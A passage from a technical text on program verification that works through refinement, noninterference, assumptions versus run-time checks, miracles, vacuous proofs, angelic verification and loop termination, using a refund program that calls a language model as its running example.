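The dining cryptographers' protocol shows which refinements the new order allows and which it rules out. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether one of them paid, without learning which one. Each pair tosses a coin that the third cannot see. Each cryptographer then takes three bits, one for each coin they can see and one that is 1 if they paid, and announces whether an odd number of them are 1. Each coin affects two announcements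 and cancels out, so an odd number of "yes" announcements means that a cryptographer paid. Morgan derives this protocol from its specification using only steps that preserve ignorance.

He then considers a version in which each cryptographer adds one coin to the payment bit and subtracts the other. The coins still cancel and the total gives the right answer, so ordinary refinement accepts it. But a cryptographer who paid and has the coins 1 and 0 may announce 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which nobody who didn't pay can announce, so the new order rejects this version.

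The method shows only that a program is no less secure than its specification, which may itself reveal something. The protocol, for instance, reveals that one of the three paid. Morgan's 2006 theory also has only one observer and leaves out loops, probability and parallel programs. Morgan (2009) later used the theory as an example of designing a refinement order for a specific purpose.

*On compositional information flow aware refinement* considers refinements that may also change how a program represents its data and what the observer can see. When these changes are allowed, refinement that preserves ignorance can't always be done piece by piece, as ordinary refinement can. Even if two statements are each refined correctly, running the results in sequence may not refine the original sequence. The paper proposes solving this with pre- and postconditions that relate two states instead of describing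 one.

### Proving noninterference

For the shop, the simplest way to keep h from the customer is not to send it to the model. *Noninterference* is the property that secret inputs have no effect on what an observer sees. We can prove some versions of it with ordinary weakest preconditions, using a technique called *self-composition*, which Clarkson and Schneider describe. We write the program twice in a row and give every variable in the second copy a new name, such as h' for h. Then we prove that if the visible variables equal their copies at the start, they also equal them at the end, whatever the secrets are. The doubling is needed because a postcondition can describe only one run, and one run of the doubled program contains two runs of the original.

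Suppose the shop builds its prompt with prompt := complaint, where the complaint is visible to the observer and h is not. For the doubled program,

wp(prompt := complaint; prompt' := complaint', prompt = prompt') = (complaint = complaint').

We assumed this at the start, so the prompt reveals nothing about h beyond what the complaint reveals. If the shop appends h to the complaint, the weakest precondition also requires h = h'. We can't assume that, so the proof correctly fails.

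Clarkson and Schneider extend the technique to any property whose violations always show up in a fixed number k of finite runs, by using k copies of the program. The extension doesn't work for generalized noninterference, where a violation is a missing run, because no finite collection of observed runs can show that a run is missing.

The technique also has trouble with the external call itself. The doubled program contains two calls, and for the postcondition r = r' we get

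wp(havoc r; havoc r', r = r') = (for all r, r': r = r') = false.

The demon can answer the two copies differently, even if both send the same prompt and it does not contain h. A noninterference theorem for programs that call a model, such as the one for the LLMbda calculus, therefore needs some assumption about how answers depend on prompts. The simplest is that equal prompts get equal answers, which treats ask as an unknown but fixed function. A model that samples its output at random violates that assumption even if h is never in its input.

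## Assumptions about the component, run-time checks and miracles

The refund program checks the model's answer, but programmers often prefer to state what they believe about a component and reason from that. Suppose the shop believes the model's answer always lies between 0 and cap. The shop can assume this in the proof, try to prove it as an assertion, or test it while the program runs.

### Assume, assert or test

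With the assumption in place of the check, the refund program is

```
havoc r;
assume 0 ≤ r ≤ cap;
pay := r;
balance := balance − pay
```

Working backwards from the shop's postcondition, the last two lines give 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance). The first two turn that into

for all r: (0 ≤ r ≤ cap ⇒ 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance)).

If cap is not negative, the strictest case is r = cap, which requires cap ≤ balance. If cap is negative, no r satisfies the left-hand side, so the implication is true for every r. The weakest precondition is therefore

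cap < 0 ∨ cap ≤ balance.

This condition is false when the cap is 50 and the balance is 30, because the model may return 40 without violating the assumption. With the same cap and a balance of 80, it is true. With a cap of −1, it is true for any balance, even an overdrawn one, which should make us suspicious.

The table compares this program with three others. The last column shows what the machine does if the belief is wrong and the model returns 60 when the cap is 50 and the balance is 80.

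| After havoc r | Weakest precondition | If the answer is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| assume 0 ≤ r ≤ cap, then pay r | cap < 0 ∨ cap ≤ balance | pays 60 |
| assert 0 ≤ r ≤ cap, then pay r | false | pays 60 |
| pay r if 0 ≤ r ≤ cap, otherwise stop with an error | false | stops, pays nothing |
| pay r if 0 ≤ r ≤ cap, otherwise pay 0 | 0 ≤ cap ≤ balance | pays 0 |

The shop can't prove the assertion, for the same reason as with the range from 0 to 20 earlier.

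The last row is the program with the slip, which compares r with cap alone. When cap isn't negative, this program and the one with the assumption both need cap ≤ balance, so trusting the model saves a branch but doesn't give the shop a weaker precondition. That branch is easy to write here because paying nothing is always safe for the account, but other programs may have no harmless fallback. The program can also query the model again, if it can handle never getting an acceptable answer.

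A stronger assumption makes the proof easier. If the shop assumes 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance), the weakest precondition is true in every state, so nothing remains to prove. But the prompt may not mention the balance, so it is hard to see why the model would always return an r within it.

Under partial correctness (wlp), a run that stops with an error can't violate the postcondition, so the condition becomes cap < 0 ∨ cap ≤ balance, the same as with the assumption. Stopping looks useless in the table because wp counts an abort as failure. A shop that doesn't mind an occasional crash can therefore use a check that stops the program instead of trusting the model. Dafny's expect statement does this. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier assumes the condition and the compiled program checks it.

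But a program can only test what it can compute. It can compare r with cap, but it can't test whether the customer deserves the money. If a proof depends on that, somebody has to assume it. Programmers also use assumptions to postpone work they could do. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) is a case study in Verus, a verifier for Rust. It begins with a version that uses assume statements for many proof obligations, which leaves key proofs informal. The later experiments are attempts to remove these assumptions.

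### A cap of −1

When cap is −1, the program with the assumption counts as correct from every balance, although no value of pay can satisfy 0 ≤ pay ≤ −1. No answer lies between 0 and −1, so the assumption removes every run from the proof. The program would then satisfy any other postcondition too, even "false":

wp(havoc r; assume 0 ≤ r ≤ cap, false) = for all r: ¬(0 ≤ r ≤ cap) = (cap < 0).

Morgan and colleagues call a statement that can establish "false" a *miracle*. Their standard example is [true, false], which promises to end, from any initial state, in a state where "false" is true. Its weakest precondition is

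true ∧ (for all v: false ⇒ R) = true

for every R, so it refines every program. Nothing executable refines it, since an executable program would then have to establish "false" as well.

They call a program S *feasible* if wp(S, false) = false in every state. A specification statement w:[pre, post] is feasible exactly when

pre ⇒ (for some w: post)

is true in every state, after we remove any subscripts from initial values. In words, whenever the caller keeps its side of the contract, some result must satisfy the component's side. The shop's assumption amounts to r:[true, 0 ≤ r ≤ cap]. Some r lies between 0 and cap only if cap ≥ 0, and the precondition "true" doesn't guarantee that, so the statement is infeasible.

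The shop can repair it by adding cap ≥ 0 to the precondition. Omitting the precondition has the same effect, because Morgan's default then requires that some r satisfy the postcondition. With r:[0 ≤ r ≤ cap] in place of the first two lines, the weakest precondition of the refund program is

cap ≥ 0 ∧ (cap < 0 ∨ cap ≤ balance) = (0 ≤ cap ≤ balance),

the same as for the program that tests the answer and otherwise pays 0. From cap = −1 the statement may now abort, so an impossible request counts as a failure instead of a success.

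### Why Morgan admits miracles

Dijkstra's first property, wp(S, false) = false, rules out miracles. In the manuscript *(A replacement of EWD416)*, he requires every basic statement, and every way of combining statements, to preserve his properties "if the whole exercise is to continue to make sense". This requirement is reasonable for a language in which every statement is meant to run.

Morgan's language also contains specifications that nobody has implemented yet, including some, called miracles, that can't be implemented. He compares miracles to negative numbers, which stand for the answers to subtractions that "won't go". Negative numbers let us subtract first and find out later whether the result makes sense.

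For example, suppose a programmer wants to set x to 0 and mistakenly decides that the last step should be x := y. The calculus then gives x:[true, y = 0] as the most general first step that would work. This step must make y equal to 0 while changing only x, which is impossible unless y is already 0. The calculation is correct, but the result is a miracle, so the programmer can't turn it into code and gets stuck. Morgan argues that allowing miracles makes the refinement laws simpler, because they need fewer conditions about when a step is allowed.

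Nobody has to write code for an external call, so nobody gets stuck in this way. The component already exists, and it returns something even when the cap is −1. An infeasible assumption about a component can therefore stay in a proof indefinitely unless someone checks its feasibility.

Miracles can also be useful parts of ordinary programs. Suppose we want z := f(c), where f is slow to calculate but easy to invert, and the variable y may already contain the answer. Morgan writes one guarded command that copies y if inverting f on y gives c, and another that calculates f(c) if it doesn't. Each is a miracle on its own, since it would establish anything when its guard is false. A choice between them is an ordinary program, because one guard is always true. The shop's test is such a pair too:

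```
0 ≤ r ≤ cap → pay := r
▯  ¬(0 ≤ r ≤ cap) → pay := 0
```

If we delete the second line and let the first stand alone, we get the version with the assumption.

### Proofs that pass because they say nothing

Engineers verifying hardware ran into this problem long ago. A requirement of the form "if a request arrives, an answer follows" holds in any design where no request ever arrives. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues (2001) with identifying such *vacuous* passes and showing how to detect them efficiently. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites their figure from IBM, where typically 20% of formulas held trivially in the first verification runs.

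Program verifiers have the same weakness. In *ProofPulse*, Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026) show a Dafny method whose precondition no input can satisfy and whose postcondition is 2 == 3. Dafny proves the postcondition from the precondition alone. A common way to detect this is *smoke testing*, which inserts "assert false" into the program and warns the user if the verifier can prove it.

Smoke testing would miss the shop's mistake. If we put "assert false" after the assumption, the weakest precondition is cap < 0. This is false for a cap of 50, so the verifier reports that the assertion may fail, and the smoke test passes. Smoke testing detects an assumption only if it rules out all runs from every permitted initial state, whereas Morgan's feasibility condition also detects one that rules out all runs from only some of those states.

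ProofPulse instead checks which parts of a program the proof actually used. If the proof of a postcondition used nothing in the method's body, the postcondition is probably vacuous. Silva and colleagues tried the tool on 252 programs written by language models, after people had judged the quality of the specifications. It flagged 13 of the 34 weak postconditions and none of the 184 strong ones. It missed the other 21 weak ones because a proof can use every line of a program and still establish very little.

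Other tools change the claim and check whether it can still be proved. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into machine-checkable form, replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol. If the old proof still works, the theorem's hypotheses are probably contradictory. The motivating case was a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. Its translation back into ordinary language had looked faithful, but no functions could satisfy its hypotheses. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which checks specifications that language models write for Java programs, tries to prove both a claim and its negation. Where contradictory contracts could make both provable, it counts the result only if exactly one proof succeeds. None of these methods is complete. *DafnyCert* (2026), a tool that certifies how strong a specification is, rejects vacuous certificates when Dafny detects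 them, but the paper acknowledges that some may get through.

A proof can also be uninformative because the program has no postcondition to prove. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Of those it accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately written specification. Vempaty and colleagues warn against treating the lack of such a reference as proof of vacuity, since a postcondition can be meaningful without one. For the programs with no postcondition, Dafny's acceptance still establishes things such as termination, but not that the program returns the right answer.

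They also built a system that requires such a reference, and tested it on two sets of Rust tasks. On one set, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests, and on the other, 229 of 1,545 did. Some of these failures may come from translation or from the tests themselves. But a postcondition can easily refer to a specification that is too weak. In one of their examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

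Run-time tests can be vacuous too. If the program fails to write to today's log and leaves it empty, a test that every refund in the log is below the cap still passes. *Bounded Loops* studies such checks in the software around language-model agents, where people write them by hand and no tool looks for vacuous ones. The shop's test doesn't require trust in the model, but somebody still has to make sure that the test isn't vacuous.

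### When every call raises an alarm

The opposite complaint about verifiers is that unknown values cause too many false alarms. *Almost-Correct Specifications* (Blackshear and Lahiri, 2013) gives the example of a C function that frees two blocks of memory. Freeing a block twice is an error, and a missing return makes the function do this when its command is READ. A verifier that allows every initial state reports this one real bug among false alarms. It warns about all six places where the function frees a block, because the blocks could already have been freed before the function ran, or could be the same block.

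The weakest assumption that removes all the warnings for this function is that the blocks are distinct, neither has been freed, and the command is not READ. The last condition hides the bug by making the faulty code unreachable, much as a cap of −1 hides the impossible postcondition. Blackshear and Lahiri therefore weaken the assumption until every part of the function is reachable again. This removes the condition on the command and leaves one warning, at the real bug.

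Das and colleagues' angelic verification extends this idea to programs with many procedures. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary verifier, which allows every value, looks for a run that violates an assertion.
2. The tool works backwards along that run to find a condition on the unknown values that would prevent the failure. The user decides which kinds of condition it may use, such as "these two pointers differ".
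3. The tool checks that the condition isn't too strong. The user can mark places that some run should reach, and the condition must not make any of them unreachable.
4. If the condition passes, the tool assumes it and returns to step 1. Otherwise it reports the run as a possible bug and continues with the remaining assertions.

For an unknown call, the tool havocs the result and then assumes a placeholder condition about it. Step 2 can replace the placeholder with a condition such as "the result is not null". The refund program also uses havoc followed by assume, but here the tool chooses the assumption.

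Das and colleagues compared their angelic verification tool with two tools that Microsoft used in practice. The Static Driver Verifier checks that device drivers use the operating system correctly, and PREfix looks for errors such as using a null pointer. Both relied on hand-written models of the missing code, but angelic verification ran without them.

| Benchmark | Allowing every value | Angelic verification |
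|---|---|---|
| 18 driver checks, 13 with a known defect | 33 reports, 25 of them false | 9 reports, none false; 4 defects missed |
| 10 Windows modules, 321,000 lines | 396 reports, most of them false | 104 reports, 11 of them false; 9 PREfix reports missed |

The counts for the Windows modules depend partly on PREfix, because Das and colleagues counted any report that matched one from PREfix as correct without checking it again. Six of the 11 false reports came from a fault in their compiler. Their tool also found 11 valid defects that PREfix had missed. It saves human work, but on the drivers it took several times as long to run as the Static Driver Verifier.

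Angelic verification missed defects because it can assume initial values that hide them. In one simplified example, a driver releases a lock twice, acquires it once, and then asserts that it holds the lock. If the driver starts without the lock, the assertion fails. But the tool may assume that the driver had already acquired the lock several times, so it reports nothing. When Das and colleagues added a small amount of code to set these initial values, the tool found all 13 driver defects, still without a false alarm. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues later built the approach into the driver verifier itself (*Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*, 2020).

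On the refund program without any check, angelic verification could easily report no warnings. If the user lets it compare r with cap and balance, it can assume 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance), which makes no code unreachable. The absence of a warning means only that *some* acceptable assumption would make the program correct. This method is useful for finding bugs in old code that calls well-understood libraries, but the absence of a warning would be a bad reason to give a language model access to the account, because nobody has checked that the model satisfies the assumption.

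### Combining both kinds of choice

Another approach is to report only bugs that are certain to be real. Infer, a program analyser developed at Meta, builds on Incorrectness Logic, a theory meant to identify such bugs. But according to Zilberstein (2026), in *Modeling Incorrectness and Unknown Functions with Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, Infer departs from the theory when a function has no specification, which causes false alarms. He proposes modelling unknown functions with a combination of angelic and demonic choice. *Mizzle* (2026) notes that his Outcome Logic can express both kinds of choice.

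The refund program shows why a bug finder might use both angelic and demonic choice. Its goal is to show that the program fails, which is the opposite of the shop's goal. One bad input is enough, so the choice of input is angelic. The bug finder can't choose what the unknown function returns, so that choice has to be demonic, and the failure must occur for every return value.

With these rules, a cap of −1 exposes a definite bug in the unchecked program, because no answer can satisfy the postcondition. That report isn't very interesting if the shop never sets a negative cap. With a balance of 30 and a cap of 50, the program overdraws the account if the model returns 40 but not if it returns 20, so the bug finder can't report a definite bug. A developer wouldn't get warnings about values that a component never returns, but the method also misses every bug that occurs for only some answers,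 including this overdraft.

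## Loops, retries and termination

When the model's output fails the shop's test, the refund program pays nothing. That is safe for the account, but a customer who is owed money would probably prefer the program to call the model again. A program that retries contains a loop, and we don't yet have a rule for loops.

### Ending within k rounds

Dijkstra writes a loop like his alternative statement, with do and od in place of if and fi:

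```
do B1 → S1 ▯ … ▯ Bn → Sn od
```

In each round, the machine executes one branch whose guard is true. When no guard is true, the loop ends normally, whereas an alternative statement would abort. Write DO for the loop, BB for B1 ∨ … ∨ Bn, and IF for the alternative statement with the same branches. Dijkstra defines a sequence of conditions:

H₀(R) = R ∧ ¬BB

Hₖ(R) = wp(IF, Hₖ₋₁(R)) ∨ H₀(R), for k > 0.

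Hₖ(R) is true of those initial states from which the loop is certain to end within k rounds in a state satisfying R. The loop rule is then

wp(DO, R) = for some k ≥ 0: Hₖ(R).

Take the loop do x > 0 → x := x − 1 od with the postcondition x = 0, for an integer x. H₀ is x = 0. One round takes 1 to 0, so H₁ is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. In general Hₖ is 0 ≤ x ≤ k, and the weakest precondition is x ≥ 0. From x = −3 the loop ends at once with x still −3, so the postcondition fails.

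### Invariants and variants

For most loops it is impractical to calculate every Hₖ. Dijkstra therefore proves a theorem that needs only one condition P and one integer expression t. Suppose that whenever P and BB are both true,

- IF is certain to end with P still true,
- IF lowers t by at least 1, and
- t ≥ 0.

Then P ⇒ wp(DO, P ∧ ¬BB). Dijkstra calls P the *invariant* and t the *variant*. Since t is at least 0 at the start of every round and drops each time, the loop can run for at most t + 1 rounds.

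He illustrates the theorem with Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two positive numbers M and N. The variables u and v start at M and N, and the program then runs this loop:

```
do u > v → u := u − v
▯  v > u → v := v − u
od
```

The invariant is gcd(u, v) = gcd(M, N) ∧ u > 0 ∧ v > 0. Subtracting the smaller number from the larger doesn't change their gcd, and each guard keeps the result positive. The variant is u + v, which drops by at least 1 in each round because u and v are positive. When the loop ends, u = v, and the gcd of a number with itself is that number, so u = gcd(M, N). From 18 and 12, the program goes to 6 and 12 and then to 6 and 6.

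Dijkstra considers an alternative statement reasonably straightforward to design, but he thinks a loop requires the programmer to invent an invariant and a variant. He also gives a version of his loop theorem without the variant, for programmers who have already proved in some other way that the loop ends.

### Asking until the answer is acceptable

Let ok(r) be the program's test for an acceptable answer, such as 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance). The simplest program that retries is

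```
havoc r;
do ¬ok(r) → havoc r od
```

Assume that in every state at least one answer is not acceptable. For the shop's test, −1 is always such an answer. We then have

H₀(R) = ok(r) ∧ R

H₁(R) = (¬ok(r) ∧ for all r: (ok(r) ∧ R)) ∨ H₀(R) = H₀(R).

The part beginning "for all r" is false, because an unacceptable answer violates it. If Hₖ₋₁(R) equals H₀(R), the same calculation shows that Hₖ(R) does too, so by induction every Hₖ(R) equals H₀(R). The weakest precondition of the loop is therefore ok(r) ∧ R, which means that the loop guarantees something only if it has nothing to do. When we include the first call, we get

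wp(havoc r; do ¬ok(r) → havoc r od, R) = for all r: (ok(r) ∧ R) = false.

This holds even if R is "true", so the problem is termination. The demon can return −1 every time, and then the program retries forever.

Partial correctness gives a different result. If the program ends, it ends with an acceptable r, and any acceptable r can be the last answer, so

wlp(havoc r; do ¬ok(r) → havoc r od, R) = for all r: (ok(r) ⇒ R).

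This is also the weakest precondition of havoc r; assume ok(r). A programmer who accepts endless runs can therefore use a retry loop to enforce an assumption about the model. When the cap is −1 and no answer is acceptable, the assumption makes the proof succeed vacuously, while the loop calls the model forever.

A real component can fail every time. A deterministic model gives the same answer to the same prompt, so if its first answer fails the test, all the others will too. If each call instead has some fixed chance of success, independent of the earlier calls, the loop ends with probability 1, but wp cannot express this.

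### Three retries and a fallback

We can make the loop end by counting the retries. Let f be a fallback value that doesn't depend on r or n:

```
havoc r; n := 3;
do ¬ok(r) ∧ n > 0 → havoc r; n := n − 1 od;
if ok(r) → skip ▯ ¬ok(r) → r := f fi
```

For a postcondition R that doesn't mention n, the weakest precondition is

(for all r: ok(r) ⇒ R) ∧ (R with f in place of r).

In words, every acceptable answer must satisfy R, and so must the fallback.

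This condition, C, can be proved sufficient by taking C ∧ n ≥ 0 as the invariant and n, the number of retries left, as the variant. The loop changes only r and n, and C doesn't depend on their current values, so C stays true. Each round lowers n by 1, and the guard requires n > 0. By Dijkstra's theorem, the loop ends with C true. If r is then acceptable, the first half of C gives R. Otherwise the last line sets r to f, and the second half gives R.

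C is also necessary. If some acceptable answer violates R, the component can return it on the first call. If the fallback violates R, the component can trigger it by returning four unacceptable answers in a row.

In the refund program, the fallback is 0, and the lines that pay r and reduce the balance require 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance). Every acceptable answer satisfies this by definition, and 0 satisfies it if balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0, which is the same precondition as without retries.

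The weakest precondition would be the same with 300 retries or none, because the number 3 doesn't appear in it. Retries don't help with a guarantee that has to cover every possible sequence of answers, but they make the fallback rarer in practice. If the program instead stopped with an error after the last retry, its weakest precondition would be false however many retries it allowed.

### Every run ends, but no number of rounds is enough

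A retry counter gives the loop a limit that is the same for all runs. Some loops always end without having such a limit. Back (1980), in *Proving total correctness of nondeterministic programs in infinitary logic*, uses this example:

```
do x > 0 → x := x − 1
▯  x < 0 → x := any natural number
od
```

Suppose x starts at −1. In the first round, the demon sets x to a natural number, and the loop then counts down to 0. If the demon picks 5, the loop takes six rounds, and if it picks a million, it takes a million and one. Every run ends, so the weakest precondition for the postcondition "true" should hold in every state.

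Dijkstra's formula gives a different answer. As in the countdown loop, H₀ is x = 0 and H₁ is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. No Hₖ holds for a negative x, because that would require every natural number to be at most k − 1. So Hₖ is 0 ≤ x ≤ k, and the formula gives x ≥ 0, which is false for −1.

The formula requires a single k large enough for every run, but here the right k depends on the number the demon picks. In Back and von Wright's game, the angel chooses the number of rounds before the loop starts. As in the copying game, the angel loses because it has to move first.

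Dijkstra's theorem doesn't help either, because this loop has no integer variant. If it had one, with the value n at x = −1, the demon could pick a number m greater than n. The variant would then have to drop m more times without being negative at the start of any round, which is impossible.

Back distinguishes *strong termination*, where each initial state has a limit on the number of rounds, from *weak termination*, where every run ends but there may be no such limit. He credits the distinction to Dijkstra. If the program always chooses among finitely many options, the two are the same. This follows from *König's lemma*, which says that an infinite tree has an infinite path if every node has finitely many branches. The possible runs from one initial state form such a tree. If no run is endless, the tree is finite, so there is a longest run.

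Unbounded choice also comes in with assumptions about fairness. Apt and Plotkin, in *Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment*, discuss a loop from Dijkstra's 1976 book:

```
b := true; x := 0;
do b → x := x + 1
▯  b → b := false
od
```

The demon can keep this loop going forever by always choosing the upper branch. *Fairness* means that the demon can't ignore the lower branch forever. With that assumption, the loop always ends, and x can be any natural number. Similarly, if the shop assumes that the model will eventually give an acceptable answer, every run of the retry loop ends, but there is no limit on the number of calls. The retry loop would therefore still fail a formula that requires one k for all runs.

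### Continuity

Dijkstra's formula relies on a fifth property of wp, besides the four listed earlier. Take an infinite sequence of conditions C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which implies the next. A statement S is *continuous* if, for every such sequence,

wp(S, for some i: Cᵢ) = for some i: wp(S, Cᵢ).

If S is certain to make one of the conditions true, there must be a particular condition that S is certain to make true.

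Back and von Wright show that assigning an arbitrary natural number to x lacks this property. If Cᵢ is x < i, the left side is true and the right side is false, because no particular upper bound on x is guaranteed.

With finitely many options, this can't happen. Each possible final state satisfies some Cᵢ, and each condition implies the next, so all the final states satisfy the Cᵢ with the largest of these indices. Back and von Wright prove that a demonic update is continuous exactly when it allows a finite, nonzero number of final states from each initial state.

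They also argue that no machine could carry out an unbounded choice. A machine choosing among infinitely many options would either spend some minimum time on each, and so might never finish, or consider only finitely many of them. This is a good reason to exclude unbounded choice from a language in which every statement has to run.

Boom (1978), in *A weaker precondition for loops*, replies that a programmer can use unbounded choice without having a machine that can perform it. In his example, a team writes the software for a computer before deciding on its page size (the size of the blocks in which it manages memory). The program begins with "page size := arbitrary positive integer", which the team later replaces with a definite number. Boom thinks the fault is in Dijkstra's loop rule, not in unbounded choice. Harel (1981) also calls the restriction to bounded choice controversial.

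For external calls, Boom's view seems more useful. The shop's use of havoc r assumes no limit on the numbers the component can choose from, but this doesn't imply that there are infinitely many.

### Strongest solutions and ordinals

To repair the rule, we can start from the fact that a loop either ends at once or does one round and then behaves like the same loop again. Its weakest precondition X must therefore satisfy the equation

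X = wp(IF, X) ∨ H₀(R).

A solution of such an equation is called a *fixed point*, and there may be several. For do true → skip od, the equation reduces to X = X, so every condition is a solution. This loop never ends, so its weakest precondition is "false", the strongest condition. In general, wp(DO, R) is the strongest solution, or *least fixed point*. Dijkstra and Scholten define the loop this way in their 1990 book and take the weakest solution for wlp.

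In Back's example, the only solution is "true", as it should be. The condition x ≥ 0 is not a solution. If x is negative, the left side of the equation is false, but the right side is true because one round is certain to make x ≥ 0 true.

The retry loop shows the difference between wp and wlp. If every acceptable answer satisfies R, the equation has two solutions:

- ok(r) ∧ R, the strongest, which is wp.
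- ok(r) ⇒ R, the weakest, which is wlp.

They differ only when r is not acceptable, that is, when the demon can keep the loop going forever. This also confirms our earlier result for the retry loop. The choice of r was unbounded, since r could be any whole number, but every Hₖ equalled H₀, so H₀ was the strongest solution.

Boom's repair keeps Dijkstra's sequence and extends it beyond the natural numbers. The *ordinals* continue the natural numbers with ω, which is greater than all of them, then ω + 1, and so on. Let Hω be "for some natural number k: Hₖ", and continue from there with the usual rule. For Back's loop, this gives

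Hω = (x ≥ 0)

Hω₊₁ = wp(IF, x ≥ 0) ∨ (x = 0) = true.

The ordinals summarize infinitely many possible runs, each of which ends after a finite number of rounds. As Boom points out, they don't mean that a run takes infinitely long.

Variants can also be ordinals. The variant must still decrease in every round, and the loop terminates because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite. For Back's loop, let the variant be ω when x is negative and x otherwise. It drops from ω to whatever natural number the demon picks in the first round, then by 1 in each later round. Back and von Wright's loop rule accepts a variant from any *well-founded* set, meaning a set with no infinite decreasing sequences.

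Programmers can use such variants in current verifiers. Filliâtre's *An example from EWD 673* verifies a loop from Dijkstra's note *On weak and strong termination* with the Why3 tool. The loop has two natural numbers, x and y, and runs until both are 0. In each round, if x is positive, the program lowers x by 1 and sets y to any natural number. Then, if y is positive, it lowers y by 1. The variant is the pair (x, y), ordered like words in a dictionary, so y matters only when x stays the same. The step from (1, 0) to (0, 1000000) is therefore a decrease.

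Boom recommends ordinals even for some deterministic programs, such as one that computes the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. An integer variant for this program would need recursion as complex as the function itself, but Boom gives an ordinal variant in one short formula.

Unbounded choice also makes termination harder to reason about. Apt and Plotkin show that termination proofs may need every recursive ordinal, roughly every ordinal whose ordering a program can compute. They also report Chandra's result that deciding whether programs with unbounded choice halt is harder than deciding which statements about natural numbers are true. Back considers either using a stronger logic, whose formulas can refer to infinite sequences of values, or restricting programs to finite choices, such as choosing an integer between two given limits, but he doesn't settle on either. The restriction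 keeps the logic simple and fits Dijkstra's framework best, but he finds it somewhat artificial from a theoretical point of view.

### Is a generated text an unbounded choice?

A language model produces text as a sequence of *tokens*, words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Suppose the list has 100,000 tokens and the provider cuts every answer off after 1,000 tokens. There are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length, and the shorter ones hardly change the total. Nobody could test them all, but the number is finite, so the call is continuous and Dijkstra's formula is correct for loops that contain it.

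If there is no limit on length, there are infinitely many possible texts, and Dijkstra's formula can fail, but only if the call is inside the loop. Suppose a loop fetches a text in its first round and then removes one token per round until none are left. With the limit of 1,000 tokens, 1,001 rounds are always enough. Without a limit, this is Back's example with the length of the text in place of x. If the program fetches the text before the loop starts, the length is already fixed when we choose k, and the formula works.

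The model picks one token at a time from a finite list, so König's lemma applies to it too. If there is no longest possible answer, an endless one must also be possible. Unless we assume some kind of fairness, a call that can return arbitrarily long texts can also fail to return, so havoc is the wrong statement for it.

### Calls that never return

A call that may never return is havoc r ⊓ abort, which guarantees nothing. No code after the call, including a retry, can improve this, because the program may never reach that code.

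The shop needs a *time-out*. For example, the program could wait 30 seconds for an answer and then give up, set r to −1 and continue. The call is now havoc r ⊓ r := −1, and

wp(havoc r ⊓ r := −1, R) = (for all r: R) ∧ (R with −1 in place of r) = for all r: R.

The second condition adds nothing, because havoc can already choose −1. With the time-out, the call is therefore equivalent to havoc r, and all our earlier results apply to it. If the program calls the model once and retries three times, it spends at most two minutes waiting. A time-out also limits the length of an answer, since a machine can deliver only so many tokens in 30 seconds. But a limit on tokens can't replace the time-out, because a server may stop responding in the middle of an answer.

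The timer must work even when the component fails. If the component is a library running inside the shop's program, it may block the code that checks the clock.

The program must also allow for what the component does after the time-out. If ask can only return a number, the program can ignore a late answer. But a payment service may receive the request, respond too slowly, and make the payment after the program has given up. If the program then tries again, the customer may get the money twice. A proof that uses havoc r for each attempt would miss this, because it assumes that a call has no further effect after the time-out.

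## Arbitrary values, unknown functions and random samples

With havoc, the answer to one call does not restrict the answer to the next, even if the program sends the same prompt twice. Programmers often think of ask more specifically, perhaps as a function, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt, or as a random process, which gives each answer with a certain probability.

### The same prompt twice

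A three-line program separates these views:

```
a := ask(prompt);
b := ask(prompt);
assert a = b
```

If each call is a havoc, the weakest precondition for the postcondition "true" is

for all a, b: a = b,

which is false. If ask is an unknown but fixed function f, the first two lines are ordinary assignments, and the assignment rule gives

f(prompt) = f(prompt),

which is true whatever f is. If each call draws a random sample, the assertion holds with some probability. For a model that answers 20 nine times in ten and 40 otherwise, two independent samples agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

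For a program with one call, havoc and the fixed function give the same weakest precondition, because f may map the prompt to any answer. The same is true when a program makes several calls but never repeats a prompt, as long as it makes no random choices of its own.

A proof with havoc covers every fixed function, since r := f(prompt) refines havoc r. A proof that treats ask as a function may not hold for havoc, as the assertion shows, because it also assumes that the same prompt always gets the same answer. That assumption is false if the component remembers earlier calls or the provider replaces the model between two calls. Under this assumption, a retry can help only if the program changes the prompt.

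### What two agent languages assume

Researchers who design programming languages for *agents*, programs in which a language model decides what to do next, have to pick one of these mathematical models before they can prove anything. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), a language model writes parts of a Haskell program, and a type checker rejects any part that breaks the programmer's rules. The paper's proof treats the language model as an arbitrary computable function that takes the prompt, among other inputs, and returns a program. The proof replaces each call to the language model with ordinary code that computes the same function, so Haskell's guarantees for ordinary programs also apply to the agent.

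They leave out the model's nondeterminism, which they consider irrelevant to the properties they study. That seems right for a rule such as "write only to this directory", because the type checker examines every generated part, however the model produced it. For programs that need equal answers to equal prompts, they suggest a wrapper that stores each answer and returns it when the prompt is repeated. This makes the fixed-function assumption true by construction. But a program that retries an unchanged prompt after a failure shouldn't use the wrapper, because it would get the stored failure back.

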